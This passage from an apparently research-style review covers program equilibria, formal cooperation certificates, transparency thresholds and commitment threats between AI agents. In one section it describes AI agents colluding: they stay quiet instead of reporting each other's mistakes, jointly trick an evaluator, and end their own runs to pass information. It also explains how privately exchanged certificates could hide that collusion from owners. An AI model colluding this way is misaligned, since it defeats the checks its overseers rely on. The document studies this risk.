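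The occasional unconditional cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. If it happens with probability ε and the largest payoff in the game is u, a player can gain at most

> u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by switching programs. With ε at 1% and u at 100, this is about 2 points.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an ideal that today's institutions and AI systems don't reach. A player would have to show that the published code controls its behaviour, and the code might expose the secrets it is supposed to protect. One suggestion is to put copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only the devices' decisions. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything a device has withheld. They also warn that agents from different developers may be unable to verify each other's devices, and may aim for different outcomes even if they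 can verify them.

### How much agents need to know about each other

Certificates reveal only part of a program's policy, so it matters how much information cooperation requires. Ordinary program games give each program the other's full text. Duclaux and colleagues model partial information by instead giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing.

Information about a program can't support cooperation if the program's owner can always make it play any move without changing what the opponent sees. When every player can do this and randomisation is excluded, the only equilibrium outcomes are provably those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This applies even if the opponent knows the program's name, its author and how it behaved in a thousand tests. A bare declaration fails for the same reason. A proof of S is different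 because a program that defects against certified counterparts can't have one.

Duclaux and colleagues ran their experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. They chose eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program first determines which of the eight it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain. It then adds up the probabilities that its opponent is one of those programs and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution. For example, DUPOC might assign probability 0.7 to facing another DUPOC, 0.2 to facing a program that always cooperates and 0.1 to facing one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.9 and it cooperates at a caution of 0.8, getting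 −1 if the opponent is the defector.

The study varied transparency from 0, where programs learn nothing about their opponents, to 1, where they learn exactly which program they face. In one version, programs are harder to tell apart when they behave alike, and in the other, when their code is similar. The study calculated the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. It also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

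Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In the behaviour-based version with a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 in the code-based version. With a caution of 1, programs had to know exactly whom they were facing. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

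At full transparency, both players used DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appeared in all of them. The sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about unresolved proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

The experiments support the idea that more information helps, at least among eight small programs. They don't show that owners would choose to provide it, because the researchers set the transparency themselves and no program could send false information.

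### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in arrangements in which AI systems check each other's work on behalf of people, so they don't regard more cooperation as good news. Suppose two agents each gain by reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means to keep quiet, so the owner who set up the checks wants both agents to defect.

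Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents as an example of puzzling cooperation. AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Duclaux and colleagues offer program games as a possible explanation for such cooperation and expect transparency to have a similar effect on advanced language models, but they haven't tested this.

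One suggestion is that designers control how much agents can learn about one another. Certificates would make this harder. Suppose an agent faces one of eight equally likely programs, four of which would keep quiet with it. Identifying the program takes three yes-or-no answers. A certificate showing that the program is one of those four supplies only one answer, or a third of the information needed to identify it, but gives the agent all the information it needs for collusion. A designer who hides the agents' code and names would also have to stop them from exchanging proofs.

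Publication gives outsiders some protection. If the published declarations state the game and what each action means, an owner can see that two agents have promised not to report each other, and can replace one of them. The owner gets no such warning if the agents exchange certificates privately.

### Declarations as demands

Credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but they also make threats more effective, as Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has credibly committed to not swerving, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

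The Prisoner's Dilemma allows a similar move. Suppose Player 2 publishes the following program, with proof that it is the one that will run:

```
DemandBot(other):
    if other is proven always to cooperate with DemandBot:
        return C with probability 1/2, otherwise D
    return D
```

If Player 1 gives in and always cooperates, they get 1.5 on average and Player 2 gets 3.5. If Player 1 refuses, both get 1, so Player 1 does better by giving in. Player 2 could demand even more by cooperating only slightly more than a third of the time, which would leave Player 1 with barely more than 1.

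In a program game, both players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can exploit the other's choice in this way. Publishing declarations over a network creates an order, which gives both players a reason to go first. If each publishes a DemandBot before seeing the other's, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and get a payoff of 1.

Publishing CertBot first is a good defence against DemandBot. CertBot checks only for proofs of S, and DemandBot can't have one because it sometimes defects against certified programs. Player 2 gets 1 by submitting DemandBot and 3 by submitting a program that honours S. But the defence fails if Player 1 can replace CertBot after seeing the demand, because Player 2 knows that Player 1 would gain by giving in. The evidence that ties an owner to a program therefore protects the owner as well as the counterpart.

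Leskelä considers a different safeguard, in which AI systems jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to verify their commitments. The systems would support it only if they expected voluntary commitments to do them more good than harm. An arbitrator could refuse to verify threats, whereas a proof checker accepts any valid proof in its language. Leaving threats out of the standard claim language would help, but anyone who wanted to make a threat could publish a proof in another language.

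### What silence means

If agents can prove that they cooperate, counterparts may suspect those that offer no proof. Economists call this unraveling. Suppose three agents cooperate in 90%, 60% and 10% of encounters and can each prove their figure. If none of them does, a counterpart expects the average, 53%. The 90% agent gains by proving its figure, which lowers what the counterpart expects of the other two to 35%. The 60% agent then gains by proving its own, and the counterpart can infer that the remaining agent cooperates only 10% of the time.

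DiGiovanni and Clifton note that unraveling can fail when counterparts aren't sure an agent can disclose, when disclosure is expensive, or when it would also expose other information, as in the war example. All three exceptions apply to certificates. Some programs honour S but have no proof of it, some owners can't afford a certificate, and others have secrets to protect.

How much others can infer from an agent's lack of a certificate depends on how common certificates are. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents are willing to cooperate, the other 40 always defect, and only willing cooperators can get certificates. Suppose also that the willing cooperators without certificates can read a counterpart's program and will match its move.

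| Willing cooperators with certificates | Cooperators among the silent agents | Average payoff from cooperating with a silent agent | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | 54 of 94, or 57% | 1.72 | 1 |
| 48 of 60 | 12 of 52, or 23% | 0.69 | 1 |

When few agents have certificates, an agent that insists on them gives up 0.72 points in each encounter with a silent agent. Insisting becomes the better policy when most cooperators have certificates. S allows either policy, because it requires cooperation with certified programs but doesn't specify how to treat others. An owner could certify that a program honours S and add a more generous rule for silent agents while certificates are rare. But defectors would earn 4 points from that rule, so it could attract more of them.

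## How much recognition work certificates save

Certificates are worthwhile only if they save agents some work. Suppose 100 owners build their agents independently, six cooperation schemes are in use, and each agent honours two of them. These numbers are illustrative, since no such population exists to measure.

### Counting recognisers, checkers and proofs

To cooperate with followers of every scheme, an agent needs six recognisers, so 100 agents need 600. If everybody uses one claim language that describes schemes by behaviour, each agent needs one checker and each owner has two claims to prove, for a total of 100 checkers and 200 proofs. With three claim languages, an agent needs three checkers to read every declaration, and its owner needs up to six proofs so that every other agent can check its claims.

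Suppose somebody publishes a seventh scheme, such as the randomised version of DUPOC that Critch and colleagues describe. This program searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time. Suppose also that 20 agents start to honour this scheme as well as their other two.

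| Arrangement | Six schemes | Total | Added by the seventh scheme | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise every scheme | 600 recognisers | 600 | 100 recognisers | 700 |
| One claim language | 100 checkers, 200 proofs | 300 | 20 proofs | 320 |
| Two claim languages | 200 checkers, up to 400 proofs | 600 | Up to 40 proofs | 640 |
| Three claim languages | 300 checkers, up to 600 proofs | 900 | Up to 60 proofs | 960 |

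One claim language halves the total, two cancel the saving, and three make certificates more work than recognition. The number of agents makes no difference to this comparison. If there are s schemes and L languages, and each agent honours h schemes, certificates need fewer pieces when

> L × (1 + h) < s.

Certificates therefore suit settings with many schemes and few languages. They save even more work if every agent uses the same claim S, that a program cooperates with every program whose certificate for S passes the checker V. Each agent then needs only one checker and one proof, so 100 agents need 200 pieces in all, however many schemes there are.

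### What the count leaves out

The count treats a recogniser, a checker and a proof as equal amounts of work, which they aren't. It also assumes that owners don't share code. If they do, recognition requires them to write only six recognisers, which everyone can copy. Certificates require one shared checker and still need 200 proofs, because each proof is about a particular program, so people have to write 201 items in total.

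Certificates save more when the agents run. If each agent examines the other 99 once, there are 9,900 examinations. With six recognisers that each search for a proof, this takes up to 59,400 searches. With certificates, it takes 9,900 checks plus 200 searches to find the proofs. At 5 seconds per search and 2 milliseconds per check, roughly the speeds in the packet-filter experiments, the recognisers take up to about 82 hours and the certificates about 17 minutes. These times are only a rough guide, because proofs about cooperation may be much harder to find than proofs about packet filters, and some recognisers don't search at all.

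The best evidence on how much work it takes to analyse programs comes from Duclaux and colleagues. They analysed all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on open questions about proof lengths. This analysis took about 20,000 lines of Lean, or roughly 250 per pairing, on top of about 119,000 lines for the proof system and the bounded version of Löb's theorem. A thirteenth program would add 13 pairings, and 100 different programs would have 5,050.

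Experts can also get such analysis wrong. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent will defect". Their answer to an exercise they call easy is that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its proof limit is large enough. Suppose there were a proof that DIMCID defects. The statement DIMCID looks for would then be provable too, because its "if" part would be false, so DIMCID would find a proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it defects. An agent whose recogniser followed the published answer would have cooperated with DIMCID and received 0. With a large enough limit, DIMCID can't have a genuine certificate for S, because it defects against CertBot, the program that cooperates exactly when V accepts.

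The count omits the work that certificates themselves require. Somebody has to write a formal specification of each scheme, and owners have to find the proofs and renew them after updates. If every agent changes once a month, 200 proofs become 2,400 a year, or up to 7,200 in three languages. A recogniser also has to examine each new version, but nobody has to rewrite the recogniser. Owners can make renewals easier by having the program run V first, because the proof can then ignore the rest of the program, and most updates probably affect only that part.

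### Names and rival languages

If declarations only name schemes, most of the saving disappears, because each of the 100 agents still needs definitions for all six names. That makes 600 definitions, and the seventh scheme adds another 100.

Claim languages could multiply, as schemes did. Chan and colleagues warn that an ID system for agents might not recognise certifications from a competitor's system, and that a dominant company could gain by keeping it that way. They compare this to a restaurant that can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Network effects push towards fewer languages, since a language becomes more useful as more agents adopt it. But these effects favour the language whose backers have the most partners, which may not be the one with the best claims.

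A single language brings the opposite risk, that nobody can replace it if it turns out to be flawed. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. Any network can claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A version with verifiable routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because it brings benefits only once enough of them have switched. If S had a flaw, an agent that moved to a corrected claim would lose cooperation with everyone who hadn't moved. It could accept both claims for a while, but would remain exposed to the flaw during that time.

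Agents don't all need to cover every language. If there are three languages and each agent covers any two, every pair of agents shares at least one. This takes 200 checkers and up to 400 proofs, instead of 300 and 600. At that maximum, the total is 600, the same as the number of recognisers.

### Translating between claim languages

Suppose some agents use language A and others use language B. The owner of an A-agent can translate both the claim and its proof into B, and a B-agent can test the result with its ordinary checker. Nobody has to prove that the translator is correct, because if it makes a mistake, the B-agent receives an invalid proof or a proof of the wrong claim and rejects it. The two agents may then miss a chance to cooperate, but the mistake can't make the B-agent accept a false claim.

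A reader could instead translate only the claim and rely on A's checker for the verdict. With a certifier's signature this is the only option, because there is no proof to translate. Somebody then has to prove that any program satisfying a claim in A also satisfies its translation into B. This is easy to get wrong. For example, "cooperates" might mean "if the program returns a move, the move is C" in A, but "the program returns C" in B. A program that runs forever satisfies the claim in A, but the rules of the game assign it D, so a word-for-word translation would present a defector as a cooperator.

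Whoever writes the translator is best placed to prove it correct, but the reader gets 0 if the translation is wrong, so it should check the proof with its own checker. The proof may also be impossible. If both languages use Peano arithmetic, B can't prove that everything A's checker accepts is true, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. The reader then has to adopt a stronger system or trust A's checker.

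Everyone can share the same translator from one language to another, so three languages need six translators, one for each direction between each pair. If owners translate their finished proofs, each reader needs only one checker, and the total falls from 900 pieces to 306: 100 checkers, 200 original proofs and six shared translators. Ten languages would need 90 translators, or 18 if all translations pass through one of the ten.

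Translation doesn't help as much with a reciprocal claim such as S. In A, S is a promise to cooperate with programs whose certificates A's checker accepts. A B-agent that reads a faithful translation but has no A-certificate learns that the promise doesn't cover it. As with two wordings of the same claim, one of the owners has to change their program so that it accepts certificates for either version of S.

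### Schemes that already cooperate

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld shows that agents often don't need to recognise each other's schemes, although the count of 600 assumes they do. DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot all cooperate with one another without identifying each other's schemes, under the following conditions. Here ε is the probability that GroundedFairBot cooperates without checking its counterpart, and θ (theta) is the probability that PrudentBot requires its counterpart to defect against DefectBot.

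| Pairing | Condition for a cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|
| DUPOC and CIMCIC, with each other or a copy | A large enough limit on proof length |
| GroundedFairBot with DUPOC, CIMCIC or a copy | ε above 0 and at most 2/3 |
| GroundedFairBot with PrudentBot | The same, and θ at most 1 − ε |
| PrudentBot with DUPOC, CIMCIC or a copy | No limit on proof length |
| Exact-copy program with any of the other four | None; both programs defect |

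The proof for DUPOC and GroundedFairBot is short. Let A be the statement that DUPOC cooperates and B the statement that GroundedFairBot cooperates, and write □B for "Peano arithmetic proves B".

1. □B → A. (DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will.)
2. A → B. (GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move.)
3. □B → B. (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. B. (Löb's theorem. Since B is provable, DUPOC finds a proof and cooperates too.)

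CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because it searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other program's, and line 2 of the argument gives that implication once CIMCIC replaces DUPOC.

The condition on θ arises because GroundedFairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, this probability is 0.9, so a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates and both players get 3. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects while GroundedFairBot still cooperates 10% of the time, so PrudentBot's owner averages 1.3 and the other player 0.9. The original PrudentBot in effect sets θ to 1, so it never cooperates with GroundedFairBot.

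Five schemes make 15 pairings, including each program with its own copy. Eleven pairings lead to cooperation when the conditions hold, and the remaining four all involve the exact-copy program. A hundred owners who each chose any program except that one, with compatible settings, would need neither certificates nor recognisers for each other's schemes. This is a stronger objection to certificates than the effort of finding proofs.

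Real programs need limits on proof length, which Oesterheld mostly leaves aside. Critch and colleagues prove that DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate when both have large enough limits. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with a limit and found that whether it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC or a copy of itself depends on an open question. PrudentBot has to prove that the other program's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit. If it doesn't, both programs defect. Even where cooperation is certain for large limits, the theorems often prove only that a sufficient limit exists, without giving a number.

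### What is left for certificates to do

Certificates do little for exact-copy programs. S is false for such a program, so its owner has to rewrite the program to get a certificate, and could just as well replace it with DUPOC. The owner may also lose by switching. Suppose 60 of the 100 agents run the same exact-copy program and the other 40 have certificates. An owner who switches alone gains 2 points with each of the 40 but loses 2 with each of the 59 remaining copies, a net loss of 38. If all 60 switch together, each gains 80 points.

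Faster checking is a more substantial benefit, because DUPOC may have to search for a very long time and GroundedFairBot has to run whatever program it meets, including DUPOC's entire search. Critch and colleagues expect that better search methods would let two DUPOCs finish on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem. They also point out that verification becomes slower the more the programs may differ. An owner could shorten the search by sending DUPOC the right proof to try first, but that proof would cover only one pairing. If 100 agents each sent a separate proof to the other 99, they would need 9,900 proofs, compared with 100 if they used S. S therefore saves work when agents meet many strangers, provided their owners can prove it.

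Certificates help most when a program is hidden or very large. DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot need the other program's text, and GroundedFairBot must be able to run it. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC does not cooperate with opponents whose code is too tangled for it to analyse, even if they would have cooperated. CertBot needs only a valid certificate, which can be zero-knowledge. To get a proof of S, though, the owner of a large neural network probably has to have a short routine choose the move. That routine may be simple enough for DUPOC to analyse directly, in which case the certificate's main advantage is secrecy.

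Games with several cooperative outcomes are less well understood. Tennenholtz's theorem describes which outcomes program equilibria can produce, and Oesterheld notes that none of the robust schemes is enough to prove it for games with any number of players. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, E for "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting.

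| Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both play C | 2 each |
| Both play D | 1 each |
| Both play E | 0 each |
| C against D | 0 for C, 3 for D |
| C against E | −2 for C, 4 for E |
| D against E | −1 for D, 2 for E |

They ask for a program that aims for C and C, settles for D and D if that fails, and otherwise encroaches. With proof searches this is an open problem, because the second search has to depend on the failure of the first. Certificates allow a simpler design, with two claims:

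> **S₁**: this program plays C if both programs have accepted certificates for S₁.
>
> **S₂**: this program plays D if both programs have accepted certificates for S₂ but do not both have accepted certificates for S₁.

```
FallbackBot(other, both sides' certificates):
    if V accepts both certificates for S₁: return C
    if V accepts both certificates for S₂: return D
    return E
```

Both claims follow from the code. Two FallbackBots get 2 each, and a FallbackBot and a program with a certificate only for S₂ get 1 each. A program with no certificate gets at most 0 against a FallbackBot, so if V is sound, neither player in a pair of FallbackBots gains by switching to another program. The design works because V only has to reject particular certificates, and nobody has to prove that a whole search fails. It doesn't solve the original problem, which is to find a program that deals with DUPOC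 and a similar proof-searching program for D.

FallbackBot also relies on everyone preferring C and C to D and D. Suppose instead that two companies can work together on either of two projects. One project gives them payoffs of 4 and 2, the other gives them 2 and 4, and each company gets 1 if they fail to agree. Each could publish a genuine certificate that its agent will join only the project the company prefers, and both would get 1. The certificates would show the conflict before either agent moved, so the companies could agree to choose the project by coin toss, which would give each 3 on average. But the certificates would also make it harder for either company to back down.
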